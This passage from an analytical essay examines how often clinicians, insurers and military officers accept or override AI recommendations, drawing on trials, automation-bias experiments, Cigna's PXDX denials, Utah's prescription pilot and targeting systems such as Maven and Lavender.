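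The last figure bears on the view that approval makes no difference in practice. If people had accepted every answer from a better AI, the combination would have done exactly as well as the AI, and g would have been zero. The loss means that, at least in these experiments, people were changing the AI's answers, and more often for the worse. This is a problem for critics who think the person has no real role, and also for anyone who defends approval steps because people catch errors. We can't tell from the averages whether people would stop a rare disaster, where the safety argument is most persuasive.

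*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that people were learning to work with AI. The loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second result is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance alone. Results also varied widely between experiments.

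Better AI may also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which recruiters using a higher-quality AI read applications less closely and performed worse than recruiters using a deliberately imperfect one.

In the 2026 analysis, people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. The pattern would make sense if people add most where they know something the machine doesn't. An acceptance rate doesn't measure any part of the task that people handle without the machine, such as the decision to start a drug in the antidepressant trial.

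## How often clinicians accept what AI recommends

Hospital doctors override about nine in ten of the drug-interaction warnings that prescribing software shows them. In a Utah pilot, doctors agreed with about nine in ten of the prescription renewals that an AI recommended. Studies of other tools have found acceptance rates almost everywhere between these two, and the most useful studies also recorded whether the advice was right.

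### Red alerts in Nairobi

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. A tool called AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. If it finds a moderate problem, it shows a yellow bell, which the officer can ignore. If it finds a dangerous one, it shows a red pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing but can do so without changing anything. A ranked recommendation usually comes before the clinician's decision, but here the officer decides first and then gets the AI's advice.

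*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, in which 52 officers worked with an AI decision support tool and 51 without it. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified 72% of the time. Since they considered only 4% of the advice unsafe or inappropriate, most of these mistakes must have come from ignoring some or all of a good recommendation, the opposite of what people who worry about automation bias would have expected.

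Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the tool, but chance could explain the difference. Experts judged the diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool. Perhaps the officers ignored too much of the advice for it to help patients, or most of the patients would have recovered anyway. A small average effect can still include large effects on individual patients. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home an infant who turned out to have a heart defect.

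An earlier study of nearly the same tool shows how much acceptance can change. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. For officers without it, Penda ran the software silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so officers who saw the alerts behaved much like officers who didn't.

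Penda then had colleagues coach the officers, and showed each officer how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records, without knowing which officers had the tool, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the tool's group. Before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors had been 4%, which could have been chance. Patients in that group were not significantly more likely to say they felt better. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

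The officers also learned from the alerts. The share of their visits that triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. An acceptance rate doesn't measure this influence, because an officer who has already avoided a mistake gets no recommendation to accept.

The coaching makes it harder to say who was deciding. By the end, at least a tenth of the officers with the tool left no red alerts unresolved. If about 4% of the advice is bad, as the experts in the later trial judged, an officer who always does what clears the alert will sometimes follow bad advice. Penda's officers kept the final say, but an employer that ranks its staff by how often they comply has moved some way from what Hobbes called counsel towards what he called command. The randomised trial added no such incentives, which may be why its officers ignored so much of the advice.

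### Warnings that doctors click past

Most hospital software that warns about drug interactions is much older than language models and follows fixed rules. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 7,098 alerts at one hospital and found that doctors overrode 92% of them. It cites other recent studies that found override rates of 91% to 96%. The 2025 review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports a median override rate of 87%, with a range of 49% to 96%.

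These figures are less alarming than they look, because many of the warnings aren't worth heeding. The same review describes a medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Staff later classed 92% of the alerts as clinically insignificant. A doctor who overrode only those alerts would have had the same override rate as one who overrode 92% of all alerts at random. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, and doctors accepted the new version more readily.

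Real doctors are probably somewhere between these two. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that repeated false alarms can lead doctors to override alerts out of habit, including those that could prevent harm. If so, each useless alert makes a doctor's approval a slightly weaker check on the next one.

Clinicians sometimes override an alert to postpone a decision rather than to reject the advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 (59.6%) and had to choose a reason from a list. In 650 of those cases, they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". Postponing is sensible if the clinician follows up, but a busy clinician might also pick whichever reason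 closes the window fastest. In written comments, some clinicians disagreed with the recommendation or said that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, while others left the matter to another doctor.

### When the advice is wrong

Doctors who dismiss drug warnings can still follow bad diagnostic advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could look at ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

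The doctors given the flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Both groups received the same advice for three of the patients, so the gap probably comes from the other three, where it would be about 29 percentage points. The doctors didn't have to use the advice, and about 70% of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

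*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy on 72 doctors, again with errors in three of six recommendations. Some doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally was, along with a green, yellow or red light for each case. Their reasoning scored 7.6 points higher out of 100. The colour came from the combined ratings of three other language models, which therefore did part of the checking that a person is supposed to do before approving a recommendation. The doctors still had to find the errors themselves, although a critic might call the light one more recommendation to accept.

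In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that was presented as the work of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
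|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The "AI system" was fake. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, points out that the experiment therefore measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they use a real product. The table also compares different mammograms, not the same ones with and without advice, so some of the errors may have been unrelated to the suggestions.

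AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes an experiment led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined 60 mammography cases alone, then examined them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool missed 14 of the cancers. The typical reader caught 71% of these when working alone but only 39% when using the tool. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these images slightly less closely when using the tool.

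False alarms did not cause the same harm. Where the tool had marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases, up from 21% without it. Readers can examine a mark and reject it, but when the tool misses a cancer, they have no mark to check. Clinicians seemed to make a similar mistake in the earlier experiment on hiding doubtful predictions, where they may have taken a missing prediction as good news. If this is right, requiring a clinician's approval catches bad suggestions better than omissions. But two-thirds of the cases in Chen's study were cancers, far more than in ordinary screening, so the size of the effect in a clinic could be quite different.

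### Ranked lists of diagnoses

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. Some radiologists worked without AI. Others saw GPT-4's single best diagnosis, its five most likely diagnoses in order with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. They then typed in their own answer.

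| What the radiologist saw | AI's accuracy | Followed the AI when right | Followed the AI when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five in order (top item) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the AI's explanation was also correct. Radiologists who saw a list gave its top item as their own answer nearly as often when it was wrong as when it was right. The top item was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis was lower on the list. Overall, radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The list improved accuracy by 2.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

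Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named diagnoses can look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others, even though one might expect a list of alternatives to encourage comparison. This would be a form of agenda control that nobody has to intend. It would also explain why radiologists could override a single wrong diagnosis more easily, since they still had to think of the alternatives themselves.

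But the three formats produced errors in different cases, and some errors are easier to accept than others. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the benefit from seeing the reasoning was no longer significant. The list may therefore have done less harm than the table suggests. Showing more of an AI's work can also make clinicians less accurate. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, optometrists gave the accepted answer 81% of the time without AI, 75% with an AI's ambiguous diagnosis, and 68% when they also saw how the AI had divided up the image.

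Some doctors who seem to follow a wrong AI suggestion would have made the same mistake alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI listened and produced diagnoses, which the doctors could see in only some of the consultations. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. About two-thirds of the apparent deference would therefore probably have happened anyway, and the remaining gap of 17 points was not statistically significant. Across all the consultations, doctors included the right diagnosis among their three answers 74.6% of the time when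 they could see the AI's suggestions and 62.3% of the time when they couldn't.

*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) reports a small Japanese trial of whether doctors find a correct diagnosis in a longer list. Twenty-two doctors read 16 written cases, with two minutes to write down up to three diagnoses for each. Half the doctors also saw an AI's ten most likely diagnoses, which included the right one in eight of the cases. When the right diagnosis was on the list, these doctors left it out of their answers only 15.9% of the time. In 14.8% of all their cases, every diagnosis they wrote down was a wrong one from the list.

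The AI's list of possible diagnoses made almost no difference to doctors' accuracy overall. Doctors with the list were right in 57.4% of cases, and doctors without it in 56.3%. They seemed to do better with the list when it contained the right answer (84.1% against 72.7%) and worse when it didn't (30.7% against 38.6%), but neither difference was significant with so few doctors. In a further analysis, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), 70% of the diagnoses written by doctors with the list were on it, compared with 55% of those written by doctors who had never seen it. By that measure, the list changed about 15% of what doctors wrote.

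A better model can produce a more useful list. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), clinicians listed possible diagnoses, then revised their lists with help from AMIE, an AI system designed for medical diagnosis. The correct diagnosis appeared in 29% of the first lists and 49% of the revised ones.

### Denials approved in bulk

The doctors in these experiments had time to read the advice, but doctors using a system called PXDX at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, appeared to have none. ProPublica reported in 2023 that PXDX checks each claim against a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. When a claim doesn't match, a Cigna doctor signs the denial. Company records showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally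 click and submit," said a former Cigna doctor, who said a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test that Nick van Terheyden's doctor had ordered, suspecting a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna wrote that the test was medically unnecessary. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Few patients reach an outside review, and Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal a PXDX denial.

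Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system is meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that patients are not denied care because reviews take place after treatment. In a later ProPublica report, a spokesperson welcomed the chance to explain the process to regulators and correct what Cigna called mischaracterisations. Two members of Cigna's health plans then sued the company in California. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), the case depends on whether an algorithm can carry out the individual review that California law requires.

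Alan Muney, the doctor who developed PXDX, told ProPublica that his team had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare. UnitedHealthcare replied that its technology allows "fast, efficient and streamlined coverage decisions" based on members' plans and clinical criteria, and that it complies with the law. It did not directly address whether it uses a system like Cigna's.

Muney defended PXDX by saying that it flagged only claims that Cigna had a right to deny. On that view, people had used their judgement when they wrote the list, and looking at each case again would only have added expense. This is reasonable for a mistyped code but much less convincing for medical necessity, which depends on the patient. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have trouble meeting the state's requirement to be objective and flexible in each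 case.

If ProPublica's account is right, PXDX is about as close as a real institution comes to Southside, the imaginary hospital where doctors approve every order. A doctor could read every file and still agree with every denial, but 1.2 seconds is too short to read a file.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions without a clinician approving each one. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement that lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. The pilot covers 192 drugs, including ones for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and doctors review the AI's output for the first 250 patients,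 according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The AI can renew only what a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, 2026).

Doctronic's AI is meant to renew prescriptions autonomously in Utah, but doctors were still checking its work during the first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (2026). In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the AI had acted alone, about six or seven of every 100 requests would have ended in a renewal that a doctor would have refused. The sample was small and the doctors were Doctronic's own, so the state has begun an independent review. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely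 renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah's medical licensing officials said the pilot blindsided them.

Utah's approach has an advantage over leaving an approval step in place indefinitely, because its first phase measures what the doctors contribute before anyone decides whether to remove them. But the 9% of cases in which doctors disagreed with the AI can't settle much until someone sorts them by reason. A doctor might refuse a renewal because the patient is overdue for a routine check, or because the drug has become dangerous for them. One refusal over a dangerous drug might justify keeping the doctors, even if ten over routine checks would not. The AI may also have been right in some of these cases.

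### Why the rates differ

Much of the spread may come from how much effort each choice takes. A doctor can usually override a drug warning with a click or two, but accepting it means changing the order. At Cigna, according to the former doctors, agreeing with the software took a click, while disagreeing meant looking into the claim. Someone who always did whatever was quickest would override nearly every drug warning and approve nearly every denial, so the two rates might not reflect different attitudes to machines.

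The consequences of a mistake, and who bears them, probably matter as well. A wrong denial costs an insurer little if 95% of patients don't appeal. A doctor who overrides a serious drug warning may harm a patient, but after dozens of false alarms the risk from any one override looks tiny. In Nairobi, the officers faced no consequences for ignoring a red alert until their employer began comparing them with their colleagues, and then they ignored far fewer. Most of the experiments on wrong advice used written or simulated cases, where a mistake hurts nobody. Doctors might be more careful with real patients, though they would also have less time for each one.

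Experience helps protect clinicians against wrong AI suggestions, but not consistently. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found a clearer difference between experience levels when the AI raised false alarms on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. The study had only nine readers, so a few individuals could account for much of the difference.

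Experienced doctors may also use the advice at a different point. In the Japanese trial, interns gave only wrong diagnoses from the AI's list in 25.0% of cases, compared with 12.5% for residents and 9.4% for senior doctors. Most interns said they had looked at the list soon after reading the case, while most of the others had thought of their own diagnoses first. Advice can also come too late. Penda's developers had considered running the AI's checks only when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back.

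An AI's advice can replace a doctor's own thinking if it comes early, but if it comes late, the doctor may have already stopped thinking about the case. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a view, but did little afterwards. A hospital with a very accurate system might reasonably show its advice first and accept that doctors will catch fewer of its errors. If the system is often wrong, the hospital would do better to make doctors commit to a judgment before they see the advice.

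## How military personnel treat AI target recommendations

The military equivalent of Utah's 91% would be the share of AI-nominated targets that officers approved, along with how many of those targets were genuine. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the main American targeting system in detail in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, but the paper gives neither figure. Outsiders can't easily work them out because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

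The armed forces may not always know whether AI helped to find a target. In February 2024, the United States bombed targets in Iraq. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, said that month that machine-learning algorithms had helped to identify them. According to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, the American military had never said this about individual strikes before. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Moore's statement suggested that AI had helped to find the target, but Central Command later said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). A command that doesn't record where each target came from can't calculate how often its personnel accept AI recommendations, even for internal use.

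The remaining evidence comes from leaks, official statements, counts of the dead and experiments on civilians.

### What Maven ranks

Project Maven began in 2017, when American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to CSIS, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and roughly 80,000 people may now use the system.

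Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and draw yellow boxes around potential targets. Analysts are responsible for checking these labels. A user can then select a detected target, and another algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares them on factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike, chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Language models now also suggest courses of action and search for patterns across thousands of detections.

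The ranked recommendation in this process therefore mostly concerns how to hit a target. An officer who rejects the top-ranked drone and sends a jet has overridden the software, but the same building gets hit. The important decision for the people inside came earlier, when the building appeared on the screen as a target and somebody agreed that it was one. An acceptance rate for Maven would mean little unless it counted decisions about what to hit separately from decisions about how to hit it.

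The user confirms the label, the choice of weapon, and the decision to strike. An analyst can confirm that a yellow box contains a truck without learning who is driving it.

A detection can matter a great deal even if a commander makes every later decision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. While most of the surveillance was trained on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

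Earlier examples of agenda control involved software that left options out, but here Maven added one. Without the detection, the commander would have had no decision to make about that vehicle. The commander could still have held fire, so it would be odd to say that Maven decided to attack. But an account that begins with the commander's order leaves out a large part of why the men died.

Maven's supporters emphasise the time it saves. Drew Cukor, the retired colonel who founded the project, said that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. It may be right, but these figures don't show how many mistakes people caught.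 Commanders can use the saved time to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets.

### The first day of the Iran war

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces hit over 1,000 targets with Maven's help. RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'* (2026) cites experts who say this was about twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. CSIS calls it ten times what was possible before Maven. The two comparisons are hard to reconcile unless they measure different things.

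Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools could cut work from hours or even days to seconds. He also said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that isn't the time anyone spent on a target, so it can't be compared directly with the time Cigna's doctors spent on each denial. With 20 people sharing the work around the clock, each target could have had nearly half an hour of one person's attention, and staff may have prepared many of the targets long before the war. The strike rate shows that close review would have needed a lot of people or a lot of preparation, but not that the review was missing.

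On that first day, two cruise missiles hit the Shajaret Tayebe Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that the strike killed 157 people, including 123 children, though other counts are higher. The mission attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. Within two weeks, Turse (2026) wrote in *Pentagon Report* that the American military had traced the strike to a "targeting error". Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but as of September the military had not officially accepted responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

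AI's contribution is much less certain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the fullest account, which comes from Bloomberg, whose sources were involved in the military's internal review. According to Bloomberg, military databases still listed the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and Maven included it among its recommended targets. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and to decisions about their team's role.

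Pentagon officials reply that Maven doesn't select targets independently and that commanders decide on strikes, but they are describing how the system is supposed to work. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg never reported that Maven ordered the attack, so all three accounts could be true. None of them establishes whether anybody looked at the school closely enough to reject the recommendation.

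It's also unclear whether the school would have been hit without Maven. The database was already wrong, and people working by hand from the same entry might have put the school on their list too. In 2003, though, they would have taken longer, and somebody might have checked a recent photograph. Maven may have caused harm by removing the delay in which a person could have noticed the mistake. If so, counting approvals wouldn't reveal the problem, because the officer who approved the site may have acted as a careful officer would, given a record labeled "Revolutionary Guard".

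Someone could probably have known the site was a school, since it was operating as one. It is harder to say whether the approving officer could have known. The specialists who might have warned the officer weren't involved, so the people who cut their staff or narrowed their role may have influenced the outcome more than whoever gave the final approval.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military also reviews planned targets more strictly before strikes. These changes might have saved the school, but Maven now does some of the checking of its own recommendations, much as the traffic lights on ChatGPT's diagnoses did some of the checking for doctors. Maven still can't correct the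 military's official databases by itself, so people have to act on what it flags.

The Pentagon's findings on the Iran school strike would settle some of this. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress asked for the findings in July, but the Pentagon still hadn't published them in late October. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

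### Lavender

The most specific claims about how soldiers review targets recommended by AI concern Israel. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the army had used a system called Lavender in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

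According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 90% were correct, and then allowed wide use of the list. Officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind each name. One source, who described the human role as a "rubber stamp", spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups' fighters are men.

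The Israeli army denied the journalists' account. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system the journalists described is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

Part of this conflict may come from the difference between rules and practice, since an army can require an independent examination while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on one. But the officers' description of a system that scores people contradicts the army's description of a database, unless the two sides use the words differently. Six people who say they used the system are better evidence than one, though nobody outside the army can check their accounts against its records.

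If the officers are right, their check did almost nothing to protect men marked by mistake. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 10 of those 100 are women. An officer who checks only the person's sex rejects the 10 women and approves the other 990. Every override is correct, yet 90 of the 100 mistakes get through. The 20-second check makes a difference to the 10 women, but for the men it changes nothing, like approval at the imaginary hospital Southside.

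If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been marked wrongly. But the army could have set a higher cut-off for some strikes than for others, and being marked didn't always lead to an attack. The rate also depends on how the people checking the sample define membership in an armed group. If they accept a loose connection, the software looks more accurate even though it identifies members no better.

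On the conditional view, the officers who approved these names could refuse but had little opportunity to learn of reasons to do so. Whoever decided that 90% accuracy was good enough knew about the errors in advance, and chose how much checking to require for thousands of people without looking at any of them individually.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars has tried to get around the secrecy by counting strikes. In December 2017, Maven reached an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces. Shabibi, who wrote up the analysis for Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The first three rows below come from a summary of the analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last row follows from the first two.

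| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but this could be chance, because 1 in 7 of the 64 earlier strikes is only about nine strikes.

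Maven was meant to help the military find more targets and strike them sooner, so it may well have contributed to the rise in strikes, but the rules had also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which lifted Obama-era restrictions (The Intercept, 2019). Those restrictions had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

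This is a serious problem for the comparison because the stricter rules covered about 15 of the 24 months before Maven arrived and none of the 24 months after. The table therefore mostly compares strict rules without Maven to loose rules with Maven. Comparing the last nine months of 2017 with the following two years would at least hold the main rule constant, though it would involve even fewer strikes.

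It is also hard to tell who carried out a strike in Somalia, because other forces bomb the country too and the United States has a history of passing off its own covert strikes as someone else's. Airwars therefore counts broadly. According to a critique on Hiiraan Online, this helps hold the United States to account but risks blaming American forces for other forces' strikes, and users of the data can draw the wrong conclusions if they ignore that risk.

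Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates claim, and that secrecy makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role across enough cases. This is a fair criticism of the advocates, who should be able to produce any evidence they have, but it isn't evidence that Maven increased harm. Asked about the findings, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but offered no figures in the reply that Bot Mutiny quotes.

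Katrina Manson, whose 2026 book on Maven is the source for much of this history, reports that its first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts. Analysts who accepted every detection from such inaccurate models would have quickly noticed the errors, so early users may have been more sceptical than today's.

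Strikes can also increase without officers deferring more to the software. Suppose officers approve half of the targets that reach them, and one approved strike in seven harms civilians. If Maven doubles the number of targets and the officers judge each one as carefully as before, they will still approve 50%, but twice as many strikes will harm civilians. People who ask only whether a human made the final decision will find nothing wrong with this, even though the software has changed how many people die.

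### Experiments with simulated strikes

Researchers can't randomly insert bad targets into a war, so Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used a simulation. For *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, they asked 135 people to play drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for 0.65 seconds. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried.

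A humanoid robot, physically present for some participants and projected on a screen for others, then gave its opinion. It described itself as fallible and said that the final decision was the participant's. Its answers were random, and it disagreed with participants half the time. Participants could change their answer and then chose whether to fire a missile, but nobody told them whether they had been right.

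Participants kept their answer 98.8% of the time when the robot agreed. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and in 61.9% their final decision about firing was the opposite of what their first answer implied. They identified 72.1% of the images correctly at first, but their accuracy fell to 53.8%, barely better than guessing, in the rounds where the robot disagreed. Having the robot in the room made no difference.

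Participants' final answers matched the robot's about 79% of the time overall, although the robot's answers were effectively random. A 79% acceptance rate in a military might therefore look like a healthy balance between trust and scepticism even if the recommendations were no better than chance.

The participants did keep some judgement, since those who had started with the wrong answer were more likely to reverse it. The published figures imply reversal rates of roughly 72% for people who were wrong and 53% for people who were right, assuming that first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree. If participants had reversed at the same rate whether or not they were right, their accuracy would have dropped to about 46%. Those who kept their first answer had also been more confident in it, averaging 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who reversed.

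It was reasonable for participants to listen to the robot, since they didn't know it was guessing and a partner designed to process images might have had a better memory than they did. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to change their minds, which suggests that they were relying on its apparent competence. But they gave too much weight to an adviser whose record they had never seen. In a second experiment with virtual robots, people again reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed, and they trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike one.

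The participants were not soldiers, so these results do not show how soldiers behave. Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to make the stakes feel high, not to resemble real targeting, and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants had only a fading memory and the robot's opinion to go on, whereas a trained officer would know more about the system's record and could wait or ask for another drone pass. But an officer with 20 seconds to assess a name on a list may not be much better off.

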